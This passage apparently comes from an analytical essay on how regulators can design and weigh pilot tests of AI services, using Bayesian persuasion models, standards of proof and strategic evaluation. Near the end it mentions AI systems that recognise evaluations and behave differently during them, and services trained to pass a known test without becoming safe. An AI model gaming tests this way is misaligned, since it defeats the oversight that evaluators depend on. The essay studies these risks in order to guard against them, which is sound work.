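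The developer's motive matters because it is why a developer with bad private news chooses an easier test. But it affects the weight of the evidence only through the design ratio, and the regulator has to estimate both percentages in that ratio. If small companies can't afford the harder test, they may decline it whether or not their services are safe, and the regulator then learns very little from their refusal.

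These percentages are assumptions. Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, studies which test a sender chooses when it already knows whether its type is high or low (here, whether the service is safe) and the receiver (here, the regulator) draws conclusions from the choice. A developer with an unsafe service wants to copy whatever developers of safe ones do. Perez-Richet shows that it is therefore enough to consider equilibria in which both choose the same test. The choice then reveals nothing about safety, but the threat of being judged by it still affects which tests developers can settle on.

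If a perfect test exists, a developer that knows its service is safe can run that test and be certain of approval. It won't accept a test it might fail, so the fixed metric, which one safe service in ten fails, won't stay in use. The developer's best visible pilot and the perfect test both could, because every safe service passes them. The developer's private knowledge therefore rules out pilots that fail safe services, but it doesn't guarantee the regulator any gain.

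If no available test can prove that a service is safe, almost any outcome is possible. Much of AI testing is probably closer to this situation. For example, developers of safe services may all stick to a weak test because the regulator would take any other choice as a sign of trouble. The regulator can at least avoid causing this by not treating an unfamiliar test as suspicious when it is harder than the usual one.

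Perez-Richet finds some of these equilibria unreasonable and argues for the ones that are best for the high type. In one application, the sender chooses only the precision of a test with normally distributed scores. A receiver who would refuse without evidence, like the triage regulator, then gets the most precise test. If she would approve without evidence and the range of precision is limited, the sender runs either the least or the most precise test. A small technical improvement or a slightly higher legal minimum could switch the outcome from one to the other.

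The result changes again if the developer has only partial knowledge and gains a little from every increase in the regulator's confidence, for example because the regulator lets the triage service into more hospitals as its confidence grows. In *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, Hedlund (2017) finds that either the developer's choice of test then reveals what it knew, or the test reveals the truth about the product. This holds at least in the equilibria that survive a standard restriction on the regulator's beliefs.

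An earlier version, Hedlund's *Bayesian signaling* (2014), uses the example of a software company that sets the terms of a free trial and has a good idea of how easy its product is to use. A company with favourable private information may have to offer a more revealing trial than it would like, to stop a company with unfavourable information from copying it. The customer takes an uninformative trial as a sign of unfavourable information. She can still end up with a lower opinion of a company that offered a revealing trial and did badly in it.

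In this model, the receiver can be better off not knowing the sender's private information at first, because the sender then has to prove it with a stricter test. Hedlund points out that a sender might therefore want to reveal what it knows before choosing a test, and the receiver might refuse to listen. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* has a similar result for tests that cost money. In its separating equilibrium, every sender except the one with the worst news runs a more informative test than it would if the receiver already knew its news.

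### When the two sides start from different priors

A developer may also be more optimistic than the regulator without having any extra information. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) assumes that the two sides openly disagree about the starting probabilities but agree on how likely each test result is given the truth. Then one side's posterior can be calculated from the other's using a formula that doesn't depend on the test.

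With only two possibilities, safe and unsafe, both sides multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the ratio between their odds never changes. If the developer starts at 0.6 and the regulator at 0.3, the developer's odds are 3.5 times as high. After a pass on the fixed metric, the developer is at 0.93 and the regulator at 0.79, and the developer's odds are still 3.5 times as high. A regulator that knew the developer's two figures, 0.6 and 0.93, could therefore work out its own posterior from its own prior without seeing the test. It should never just adopt the developer's 0.93, which partly reflects optimism that didn't come from the pilot.

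Disagreement with the regulator doesn't give the developer what Alonso and Câmara call "more ways" to persuade, because the possible combinations of posteriors correspond one to one with those under a shared prior. In the triage example, the developer's best pilot still passes all safe services and 1 in 7 unsafe ones, but the optimistic developer expects to win approval 66% of the time, while the regulator expects to approve 40% of the time. An optimist also gives up less by accepting a perfect test. By its own estimate, its chance of approval would fall from 66% to 60%, compared with a fall from 40% to 30% for a developer that agreed with the regulator.

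When there are three or more possibilities, the developer can sometimes exploit the disagreement. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy and can design a pilot of it. The policy's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7, and he knows that the politician expects less.

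The pilot's designer thinks that revealing the exact value would probably disappoint the bureaucrat, so she chooses a pilot that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it isn't, he rules out the middle value and his estimate rises to 1.83. She puts the chance of this at 90%, and he puts it at 60%. She therefore expects the pilot to raise his average effort to 1.8, even though she believes the policy is most likely worth 1. The bureaucrat applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. A regulator faced with a pilot that answers an oddly narrow question could ask how likely the developer thinks each answer is.

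The source of the developer's optimism matters. If it comes from private tests, the regulator should ask to see them, and a refusal is evidence of the kind discussed above. If it comes only from temperament, the regulator learns nothing about the service from it. If the two sides disagree about the false pass rate itself, the formula doesn't apply until they settle that disagreement by re-examining the test's design.

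### Do people discount correctly?

This arithmetic would matter less if people made roughly the right allowance by instinct. In *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested whether they do, using a simplified version of the two-city model by Di Tillio and colleagues in a Montreal laboratory. Each of two bins held 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal probability. A researcher chose one bin to show to an evaluator, who then accepted or refused the project. Accepting earned the evaluator one point for each red ball across the two bins, while refusing earned a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned money only if the evaluator accepted.

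Each session had 30 rounds in which the researcher knew nothing beforehand, followed by 30 in which the researcher secretly saw the colour of one bin before choosing which to show. The researcher should show that bin if it is red and the other bin if it is blue. Without private knowledge, the project is worth 75 points on average when the bin shown is red and 25 when it is blue. If the researcher has private knowledge and uses it well, the averages are 67 for red and 0 for blue.

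The private knowledge should therefore change the decision in only two situations. An evaluator with 70 points should stop accepting after red, and one with 10 points should stop accepting after blue. In three sessions, 18 people played researchers and 18 played evaluators. In a fourth session, another 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed the best strategy. The table gives the share of projects that evaluators accepted.

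| Fixed sum and colour shown | Researcher's private knowledge | Correct share | Human researchers | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points, red | No | 100% | 51% | 65% |
| 70 points, red | Yes | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| 10 points, blue | No | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| 10 points, blue | Yes | 0% | 43% | 37% |

Evaluators moved in the right direction, but far too little. Both drops were statistically significant with the computer, but neither was with human researchers. Degan and colleagues suggest that some evaluators were naive about the manipulation and that others were unsure what the researcher would do.

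Some of these apparent mistakes lost evaluators very little, and others weren't mistakes. The human researchers followed the best strategy only 84% of the time, so by the paper's formula, a blue bin from one of them meant a project worth about 12 points, and a red bin meant about 69. An evaluator with 10 points was therefore right to accept a project after seeing a blue bin, and one with 70 points lost only about one point by accepting after a red bin. The computer session is better evidence of real error, because a blue bin there meant that the project was certainly worthless, and evaluators still gave up 10 points for it 37% of the time.

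The triage regulator most resembles the evaluator with 70 points, since it would refuse without good evidence. If those evaluators had discounted correctly, private knowledge would have reduced the researchers' chance of success to zero. Instead, the researchers' chance rose from 29% to 34%. The evaluators' average earnings, with human and computer researchers combined, fell from 69.9 points to 68.4, so they would have done better by refusing everything. Professional regulators with time and statisticians might well do better, but the experiment is a good reason to write the calculation down rather than rely on general scepticism.

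In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran an experiment with 384 New York University undergraduates, varying how likely senders were to be held to a reporting rule they had announced. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. Before the draw, the sender announced a rule for what to report about each colour. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly change the report, but the announced rule still applied with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. In some sessions senders could lie about the colour, and in others they could only tell the truth or stay silent.

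The sessions with 80% commitment are much like the mixture calculation with q at 20%. In theory, a sender who is free to lie but fully bound by the announced rule should announce that it will report red for half of the blue balls. A sender who is bound only 80% of the time should announce a more honest rule, reporting red for three blue balls in eight, to offset the receiver's suspicion. In the experiment, senders' announced rules scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), while their secret changes scored 0.02. Receivers responded more to the announced rule when it was more likely to bind. Many receivers didn't follow Bayes' rule, but their behaviour was systematic.

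Theory predicts that when senders are fully committed to a reporting plan, receivers should learn as much from senders who can lie as from senders who can stay silent but not lie. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers learned more when senders could not lie. The researchers trace much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had made no commitment. This is an argument for making a developer's results verifiable even when the developer is bound to a plan.

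### Discounting by a fixed rule

Many regulators will want a standard rule that staff can apply to every report. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study how an experimenter should design a trial when someone else will apply a fixed rule to the data (*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*). They prove that under some rules, more informative data leads to worse decisions on average. This can't happen when the decision-maker always takes the best action given her posterior beliefs.

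In the triage example, suppose the regulator approves any service that is more likely than not to be safe, although its own stakes call for a probability of at least 0.75. Without a pilot, it refuses and gets a payoff of 0. A pass on the first test, which has a 30% false pass rate, gives a posterior probability of 0.56 that the service is safe. The regulator therefore approves every service that passes and loses 0.36 on average, so it would have been better off without the pilot.

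Iqbal and Rainforth also show how well an experimenter can adapt to a rule. In one simulation, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept it. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and wants to be at least 80% sure. A design trained on the customer's rule put 96% of its first five inspections in the four suspect zones. A design that ignored the rule put 15% there, usually stopped once the manufacturer was satisfied, and persuaded the customer less than 1% of the time. The adaptation was mostly good here, because it gave the customer evidence about the zones she suspected. But the simulated manufacturer also wanted the right decision, while the triage developer wants approval whether or not it is the right decision.

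The training method only requires running the rule on simulated data, so a developer could use it against any discount that a regulator applies mechanically. Suppose the regulator subtracts five percentage points from every reported accuracy figure and requires 90% after the subtraction. The developer then needs to report 95%, which it can reach by replacing some of the hard cases with sprains and coughs. A rule that started from the mix of cases would give those extra points no weight.

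## Announcing the standard of proof before the pilot

Even a regulator that weighs the result well gains nothing from the developer's best visible pilot, because the developer aims for the lowest posterior that wins approval. The regulator can change that aim without controlling the pilot's design. Before the pilot, it announces the posterior it will require, called the bar, and sets it above its approval threshold.

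Suppose the triage regulator announces a bar of b, which is at least 0.75. The developer now aims for a posterior of exactly b, as it aimed for 0.75 before, and wins approval with probability 0.3/b. Each approval is worth 4b − 3 to the regulator, so its average gain is

(0.3 / b) × (4b − 3) = 0.3 × (4 − 3/b)

| Bar | Chance of approval | False pass rate | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 14% | 0 |
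| 0.80 | 37.5% | 11% | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 33% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 32% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |

With a bar of 0.9, the regulator approves 100 of every 300 services, 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe. It gains 90 from the safe services and loses 30 from the unsafe ones, for a net gain of 60, or 0.2 per service. The developer accepts this bar because a one-in-three chance of approval is better than none. Its chance of approval is about seven percentage points lower than with a bar of 0.75, entirely because the regulator approves fewer unsafe services.

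The regulator gains because the bar differs from its threshold. If its threshold were also 0.9, it would gain nothing from the same test.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies this order of moves in a general model, where the receiver commits to a decision rule before the sender chooses a test. The paper shows that a receiver who just does what looks best after each result can lose the entire value of perfect information. If she knows which tests the sender can run, she can avoid this loss by threatening to make the decision the sender likes least unless it runs the test that is best for her.

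### A bar that no test can reach

The formula suggests a bar of 1, but real tests make mistakes. Suppose the best feasible test passes 95% of safe services and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 19, so the posterior odds can reach at most 3/7 × 19 = 57/7, a probability of 0.89.

With a bar of 0.89, the developer has to run essentially the best test. The developer wins approval 32% of the time, and the regulator gains 0.3 × 0.95 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.18. With a bar of 0.9, nobody can win approval and the regulator gains nothing, so it would do better with almost any bar between 0.75 and 0.89.

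A regulator that is unsure how accurate the tests are should therefore set a lower standard of proof. Suppose it thinks the best test is equally likely to have an error rate of 5% or 7%. If the rate is 7%, the posterior cannot exceed 0.85. A standard of 0.89 works only if the rate is 5%, for an average gain of 0.09, while a standard of 0.85 works in both cases and yields an average gain of about 0.13.

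The threat to punish all but the best test has the same weakness, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. If the developer can't run the test that the regulator has in mind, every available choice triggers the punishment. They show that a quota minimises the regulator's worst-case regret when the regulator knows neither the developer's bias nor which tests it can run. For example, a regulator with 100 similar applications could promise to approve exactly 32, choosing those with the strongest evidence. A developer could not win more approvals by weakening its tests, so if it cared even slightly about safety, it would run the most accurate ones.

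Quotas seem a poor fit for safety licensing, though. Under a quota, a developer that cares only about the number of approvals has no reason to test well. If it provided no evidence, the regulator would have to approve 32 services at random and would lose 0.58 per application.

### The temptation to relent

Suppose the regulator has announced a bar of 0.9 and the pilot gives a posterior of 0.8. Approving is worth 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, and refusing is worth 0. The pilot is over, so a refusal can no longer improve its design. The regulator will be tempted to approve, and a developer that expects this will ignore the bar and aim for the threshold of 0.75, where approving and refusing are worth the same.

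The regulator has a reason to enforce its bar if it expects more applications. A credible bar of 0.9 is worth 0.2 to it per application. Relenting is worth at most 0.6, when a result falls just short of the bar, so three future applications are enough to outweigh it. An agency that licenses medical software every month therefore has much more reason to protect its reputation than a city that will only ever rule on one robotaxi company.

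Relenting can also seem humane, since the service would probably help patients. Adusumilli and Vemulapati name three drugs, Makena, Exondys 51 and Aduhelm, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved even though the evidence of benefit was limited by its conventional standard. An urgent need for new treatments was central to the justification for each approval. Each exception may have been defensible, but other companies will consider such exceptions when they plan their trials.

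Writing the exceptions down in advance would help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends specifying standards of evidence before testing where feasible, and having assessors justify them by how severe errors would be, whether anyone could reverse them, and what alternatives exist. A regulator could announce a bar of 0.9 for triage in general and 0.8 for hospitals that can't find enough nurses. It could then approve at 0.8 in such a hospital without breaking its commitment. A credible prospect of inspection can also create a bar, because a developer may aim high enough to avoid being inspected.

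The regulator also has to decide which standard to announce. A fixed statistical standard is easy to check. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models the FDA's usual standard as two trials that are each significant at the 5% level, but argues for a threshold tailored to the context. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) explains that context matters because, if approval is profitable enough, companies will submit products they know don't work and hope for a lucky result.

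In the triage example, requiring a posterior of 0.9 means using a test that 1 in 21 unsafe services pass. A developer that knew its service was unsafe would pay for this test if approval were worth more than 21 times the test's cost. If so many of these developers applied that the prior fell from 0.3 to 0.15, a pass on the same test would give a posterior of only 0.79. A regulator that had announced a posterior of 0.9, and kept its estimate of the prior up to date, would then ask for a harder test, while one that had announced a fixed false pass rate would keep accepting the same test.

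### When research costs the developer money

So far, a higher standard of proof has hurt the developer only by lowering its chance of approval. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds the cost of research and the losses from delay. In its model, a developer pays to gather evidence gradually, everyone sees the results, and the developer can stop at any time. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements that roughly follow the history of American drug regulation.

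Under developer authority, the developer decides when to stop testing and may ask for approval only once. The regulator must then make a final decision to approve or reject. The developer stops as soon as the posterior reaches the approval threshold, so the regulator gains nothing. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American drug companies could take a drug to market whenever they wanted and let doctors and patients decide whether to use it.

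If neither side can make promises, the regulator can also answer "not yet". Because it doesn't pay for the research, it asks for more proof than its threshold requires. The developer expects a longer and more expensive pilot, so it gives up sooner after bad news. Congress gave the FDA powers of this kind in a 1938 law, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people.

In the third arrangement, the regulator commits to a standard of proof at the start, as the FDA has arguably done since Congress strengthened its powers in 1962. The best standard is above the threshold but below what the regulator would demand without this commitment. By promising not to keep asking for more, the regulator persuades the developer to continue for longer after bad results, and both sides do better than they would without the promise.

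The table applies the model to the triage service but leaves out the cost of delay. It assumes that research is expensive enough for the developer to give up at a posterior of 0.1 when the bar is 0.75.

| Bar | Posterior at which the developer gives up | Chance of approval | Safe services that never win approval | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 31% | 23% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.13 | 24% | 32% | 0.10 |
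| 0.93 | 0.16 | 18% | 45% | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.26 | 6% | 80% | 0.06 |

The regulator does best by setting the standard of proof at about 0.93. With a higher standard, it loses more from safe services that the developer abandons than it gains from better evidence about the rest. If it didn't commit to a standard in advance, this regulator would never approve anything, because it loses nothing by waiting and more evidence is always useful. The developer would expect this and never start the pilot.

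Developer authority can still be best for society, counting both the regulator's and the developer's gains. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the developer, in the same units as the regulator's gain. At a bar of 0.93, the developer expects to gain 0.05 after research costs, and the total for both is 0.18. Under developer authority, the developer gains 0.17 and the regulator nothing, so the two arrangements are about equally good. But if the developer's stakes and research costs were both twice as large, the total would be 0.33 under developer authority and 0.23 with the bar.

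Henry and Ottaviani prove that developer authority gives the higher total payoff whenever research is expensive enough. One reason is that developers always give up on some good products too early, and a higher standard of proof makes this worse. The other is that the regulator ignores the developer's profit, so it may demand more proof than is best for society as a whole.

This conclusion depends on counting the developer's profit as a benefit to society. If the regulator's gain of 1 leaves out what hospitals pay for the service, the developer's revenue is just a transfer from hospitals, and adding it would overstate the total. A regulator that cares only about patients never does better under developer authority, where its gain is zero. Research costs are also lower for some AI systems than for drugs. A developer can test a triage service on thousands of recorded cases without recruiting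 patients, although live trials will still be expensive.

A regulator that does count research costs may want a higher standard of proof for some products, to stop developers from running long trials with little chance of success. It can block research altogether if the prior is very low. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to stop human trials before they begin. In 2013, the agency put 8.9% of 1,410 applications on hold and later allowed about half of the trials it had held.

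The middle arrangement is fragile. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) points out that the developer in this model must either continue testing or drop the product. If the developer could pause testing without dropping the product, the regulator could no longer force it to continue, and a wide range of outcomes would become possible.

Regulators also have ways to keep a discouraged developer testing. In work by McClellan that Henry and Ottaviani describe, the regulator starts with a high bar and lowers it step by step when bad news would otherwise make the developer quit, but never below the threshold. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes that the regulator pay part of the trial's cost. In the triage example, a subsidy that halved the developer's costs would raise the regulator's gain at a bar of 0.93 from 0.13 to 0.19. But if approval is worth 1 to the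 developer, the subsidy would cost 0.12, which is more than it adds to the regulator's gain, so the regulator would do better not to offer it.

### A minimum value for the whole design

The regulator can also apply its standard to the design instead of the result. Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose that the regulator announce the lowest expected benefit it will accept from a pilot and promise to let the developer run any design that meets this minimum. After the pilot, the regulator approves or refuses according to its ordinary threshold.

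Suppose the triage regulator sets the minimum expected benefit at 0.2. If a test passes every safe service and a share f of unsafe ones, its expected benefit is 0.3 − 2.1f, so f can be at most 1 in 21. The developer chooses the same test it would have chosen with a bar of 0.9. In the earlier pilot with hard cases, a minimum of 0.12 would rule out the version with 107 cases and allow the one with 150.

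The advantage is that the regulator no longer has to refuse a service it would like to approve. If a pilot worth 0.2 on average happens to give a posterior of 0.8, the regulator can approve the service. It may still be tempted to accept a weak design, because a weak pilot is better than none. But a weak design is easier to refuse before the pilot runs, since the developer can submit a better one the following week.

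The regulator also doesn't need to know the developer's costs or profits. This is useful because a developer could exaggerate its costs to get a smaller trial accepted, and because regulators often have to treat all applicants alike. Each developer looks for the cheapest design that meets the minimum.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati work out that design for a trial comparing two treatments. The developer pays for each patient and can stop the trial at any time. Without a minimum, it would stop as soon as the estimated benefit was barely positive. With a demanding enough minimum, it needs a clearly positive estimate early in the trial, though the required estimate falls as the trial goes on. Both sides want to learn quickly, so they agree on how to divide the patients, with more in the group whose outcomes vary more.

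They then fitted the model to drug trial data. They assumed that a typical late-stage trial had 300 patients and cost $41,000 per patient, and that approval alone was worth $46.3 million to the company. They estimated the prior from a large database of past trials. They set the minimum at the expected benefit of a conventional trial with 300 patients.

In a million simulated trials, the developer's best design met this minimum with about 48% fewer patients on average, saving almost $6 million per trial. About 86% of the trials stopped before reaching 300 patients. If a trial continued past about 530 patients, any positive estimate was enough for approval.

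The company keeps all of these savings unless the regulator raises the minimum. If the regulator raised it until the average trial had 300 patients again, the expected benefit would increase by only 3.2%. Companies therefore bear most of the waste in conventional trials, at least with these numbers. An AI developer whose test cases cost a few dollars each would save much less money.

The proposal relies on a shared prior, because the expected benefit of a design depends on how likely the system is to be safe. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials allows companies to base priors on earlier trials. Adusumilli and Vemulapati think this works best for follow-up treatments and less well for the first of a kind. Many AI systems are the first of their kind, and a developer with an optimistic prior could make a weak pilot look valuable. The noise limit also applies here. If the best test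 passes 95% of safe services and 5% of unsafe ones, no design can meet a minimum above 0.18.

### Approval that the regulator can take back

Regulators can often monitor a system after approval and withdraw it if it causes harm, so it seems natural to ask for less proof. Suppose a regulator that monitors an unsafe triage service catches the problem quickly enough to reduce the loss from 3 to 1. The approval threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

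If the regulator approves at its new threshold, the developer aims for 0.5 and wins approval 60% of the time, as it did when it aimed for checked use. Of 100 services, the regulator approves 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones. Monitoring has made each unsafe service a third as harmful, but the regulator now approves three times as many of them, so its gain is still zero and the developer gets the whole benefit of the monitoring.

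If the regulator keeps the old bar of 0.75, it approves 30 safe services and 10 unsafe ones and gains 0.2. A bar of 0.9 would raise the gain to 0.27. The regulator benefits from monitoring only if its bar stays above the threshold. Developers will argue that a reversible decision needs less proof, but this is true of the threshold, not the bar.

Monitoring also reduces the loss only if somebody acts on what it finds. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes AI permissions that lapse automatically. The developer files a record with an expiry date, a level of monitoring and a fallback for when the system has to stop. Running the system past that date, or after an alarm, would breach a duty the developer had filed, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether the developer had been reasonable. The nearest existing examples are airworthiness certificates, which remain valid only while the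 owner maintains the aircraft, and accelerated drug approvals, which the regulator may withdraw if later studies fail.

A strict standard of proof isn't always right when the regulator can revoke approval. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) extends the earlier model to include learning after launch. The regulator sets one standard for approval and another for withdrawal, while the developer pays for the tests before launch and decides when to give up. The paper compares the regulator's best standards with those of an ideal planner who also controls the testing.

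How strict the announced standard should be depends on how much of a safe product's benefit goes to people other than the developer. If the developer keeps most of the benefit, it will test for too long in the hope of approval, because it doesn't bear the harm from an unsafe product. The regulator should then be stricter than the ideal planner about both approval and withdrawal. If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the developer will give up too early, and the regulator should be more lenient than the planner about both decisions.

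Henry and colleagues find that if the developer is liable for harm, the regulator in the first case can set both standards at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive testing. In the second case, the regulator should shield the developer from liability, because liability would only make the developer give up sooner. A triage service that saved hospitals far more than they paid for it would be closer to the second case. In the example with a bar of 0.75 and a loss of 1, testing is free, so the regulator has no reason to be lenient.

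### Promising not to look again

The power to withdraw approval can itself deter developers. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies a regulator that can learn a product's true effects only by allowing it. The regulator can reverse its decision after the first period, but reversal is costly.

Suppose the gain of 1 and the loss of 3 from the triage service are now per year. The first year of use reveals whether the service is safe, and a safe one would run for nine more years. If the regulator approves at the prior of 0.3, without a pilot, it loses 1.8 on average in the first year and gains 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 later. Approving is better than refusing if reversing the approval would add a loss of less than about 1.3. If that loss would be larger, the regulator should refuse, or ask for a pilot first.

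Suppose a pilot has raised the posterior to 0.9, the developer earns 0.1 a year, and removing the service would cost the developer 15. If it launched, the developer would expect to earn 0.91 in total and pay 1.5 for removal, so it won't launch. If the regulator promises never to review its approval, the developer will launch, and the regulator expects to gain 0.6 a year for ten years. The promise is worth making, even though it would leave some unsafe services in use.

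Compensating the developer for part of the removal cost would be better still, because the regulator could then withdraw unsafe services without deterring developers from offering safe ones. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a promise to withdraw approval only in the worst cases. This promise is harder to keep than a promise never to review, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but not which standard it applied.

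Such promises seem hard to justify for most AI services. The developer in the example stays away only because removal costs 150 times its yearly profit, and switching off software is usually much cheaper. A regulator that has promised not to look again also can't respond to a fault that the pilot didn't reveal.

A developer may also make reversal more expensive on purpose. American and European regulators allowed Facebook to buy WhatsApp in 2014. The US Federal Trade Commission later sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which would make a break-up more costly. With the triage service, hospitals might dismiss the nurses who used to do the work, which would make the service more expensive to replace. An unsafe service with nine years left would do harm worth 27, so if replacing it cost more than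 that, the regulator would leave it running even after learning that it was unsafe. To prevent this, the regulator could approve the service only on condition that hospitals keep enough trained nurses to take over.

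## When the regulator should write the test itself

If the regulator only sets a bar, the developer still chooses the test, and the regulator has to stick to the bar even when a good service falls just short. The regulator could avoid both problems by writing the test itself. It would set the cases, metric, pass mark and length, and every developer seeking approval would take the same test.

Suppose the official test for triage passes 95% of safe services and a share f of unsafe ones. If the regulator approves every service that passes, its average gain is

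0.3 × 0.95 − 0.7 × f × 3 = 0.285 − 2.1f

which falls to zero when f is about 13.6%. If more unsafe services than that can pass, a pass leaves the posterior below 0.75. The regulator then refuses whatever the result, so the test is worthless.

| Share of unsafe services that pass | Posterior after a pass | Regulator's gain | Gain if the law makes it approve every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
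| 5% | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0 | −0.135 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0 | −0.345 |

The developer's best visible pilot is worth nothing to the regulator, so any official test is better if fewer than 13.6% of unsafe services pass it. With a credible bar of 0.9, the developer's own test is worth 0.2 to the regulator, and an official test is worth more only if fewer than about 4% of unsafe services pass it. If 10% pass, the official test is worth less than half as much as the developer's test under that bar.

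One clear advantage of the official test over a bar is that the regulator doesn't have to keep a promise it would rather break. With a false pass rate of 5%, the posterior is 0.89 after a pass and 0.02 after a fail, so the regulator will want to approve in the first case and refuse in the second.

### Faults the regulator hasn't thought of

The developer has usually watched its system make mistakes, and the regulator may never have used it. Suppose each unsafe service has one fault, and the official test reliably catches the faults the regulator thought of but passes services with any other fault as often as safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1 divided by the share of unsafe services whose faults the test misses. Approval requires a ratio of at least 7, so the test must catch at least six in seven unsafe services.

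If the regulator can think of the faults in only eight out of ten unsafe services, its test is worthless. A developer that knows the faults in 19 out of 20 could meet a bar of 0.85, and the regulator would gain about 0.14.

A bar also gives the developer a reason to disclose the faults it knows about, because it has to show that its test covers enough of them, whereas under a mandate, a developer that knows of a fault missing from the official test does best to keep quiet. But a bar requires the regulator to judge how much the developer's test covers. Checking a list of faults is often easier than writing one, but a regulator that can do neither can't enforce a bar properly.

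### Training to a known test

The false pass rate of an official test can rise once developers know what is in it. Suppose 5% of unsafe services pass at first. If developers then take one in eleven of the unsafe services that failed and train them to pass without making them safe, the regulator no longer gains anything by writing the test itself.

Training for the test can benefit patients, for example when the test contains many children with abdominal pain and the developer improves its service for them. It becomes a problem when the score improves but the rest of the service doesn't. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Some smartphones similarly boost their performance during common benchmarks.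 If an AI system recognises a test and behaves differently during it, the results are less informative, whoever designed the test.

### Published tests and private ones

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, studies how much an evaluator should reveal. In its model, a task is anything the evaluator can score, from a single question to a whole benchmark. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then chooses its model. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society, weighted by how often people encounter it, but knows only some of these tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

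Their first theorem is that if the evaluator doesn't know every task, no published fixed test can guarantee the best model for society. The developer can ignore tasks outside the test without lowering its score. To prove the theorem, they take a model that doesn't come top on the published test and suppose there is a missing task on which it is far better than the rest. The theorem doesn't imply that performance outside the test will be bad, because skills overlap. For example, training a triage service on chest pain may also make it better at assessing breathlessness.

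Suppose the evaluator privately draws one task at random from those it knows. The developer's best response is to maximise its average performance over all the tasks it thinks might come up, including any that the evaluator doesn't actually know. Truong and colleagues prove that a random private test therefore rewards a strictly larger set of tasks than any fixed test, if the developer knows all of the evaluator's tasks and thinks some others might appear.

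They also limit how far the developer's choice can fall short of the best model for society:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × distance between the developer's beliefs and society's priorities

B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is 0 if the developer thinks each task is as likely to appear as it is important to society, and 1 if the developer expects only tasks that have no importance to society. Since the shortfall can't exceed B, the bound is informative only if the distance is below a quarter. The benefit also depends on the developer overestimating what the regulator knows about the model's faults. A developer that correctly guessed which faults the regulator knew about would prepare only for those.

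Repeated use erodes this benefit. Suppose the evaluator draws k tasks in each round from the same distribution, and the developer sees them afterwards. If the developer's beliefs start out matching society's priorities, then after t rounds the bound becomes

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × kt / (kt + number of possible tasks)

The fraction is the weight the developer now gives to what it has seen in earlier tests. The evaluator can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. A triage regulator can't reduce the number very far, because it needs at least 107 hard cases to approve anything. If it drew 107 from a pool of 10,000 for each pilot, and developers shared what they saw, the fraction would be about 1% after one pilot and 18% after twenty.

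Truong and colleagues propose to keep correcting the test. In each round, the evaluator finds an area that it has under-tested and shifts some of the weight towards it. The test's initial bias shrinks by a constant proportion each round, down to a floor that depends on how narrow the corrections are. With a correction rate of 10%, about 12% of the initial bias is left after 20 rounds, not counting the floor. The evaluator could use users' reports of failures and regular audits of coverage to find under-tested areas.

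Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills, so it could use only 90 of the tasks. The developer had a fixed budget to divide between skills.

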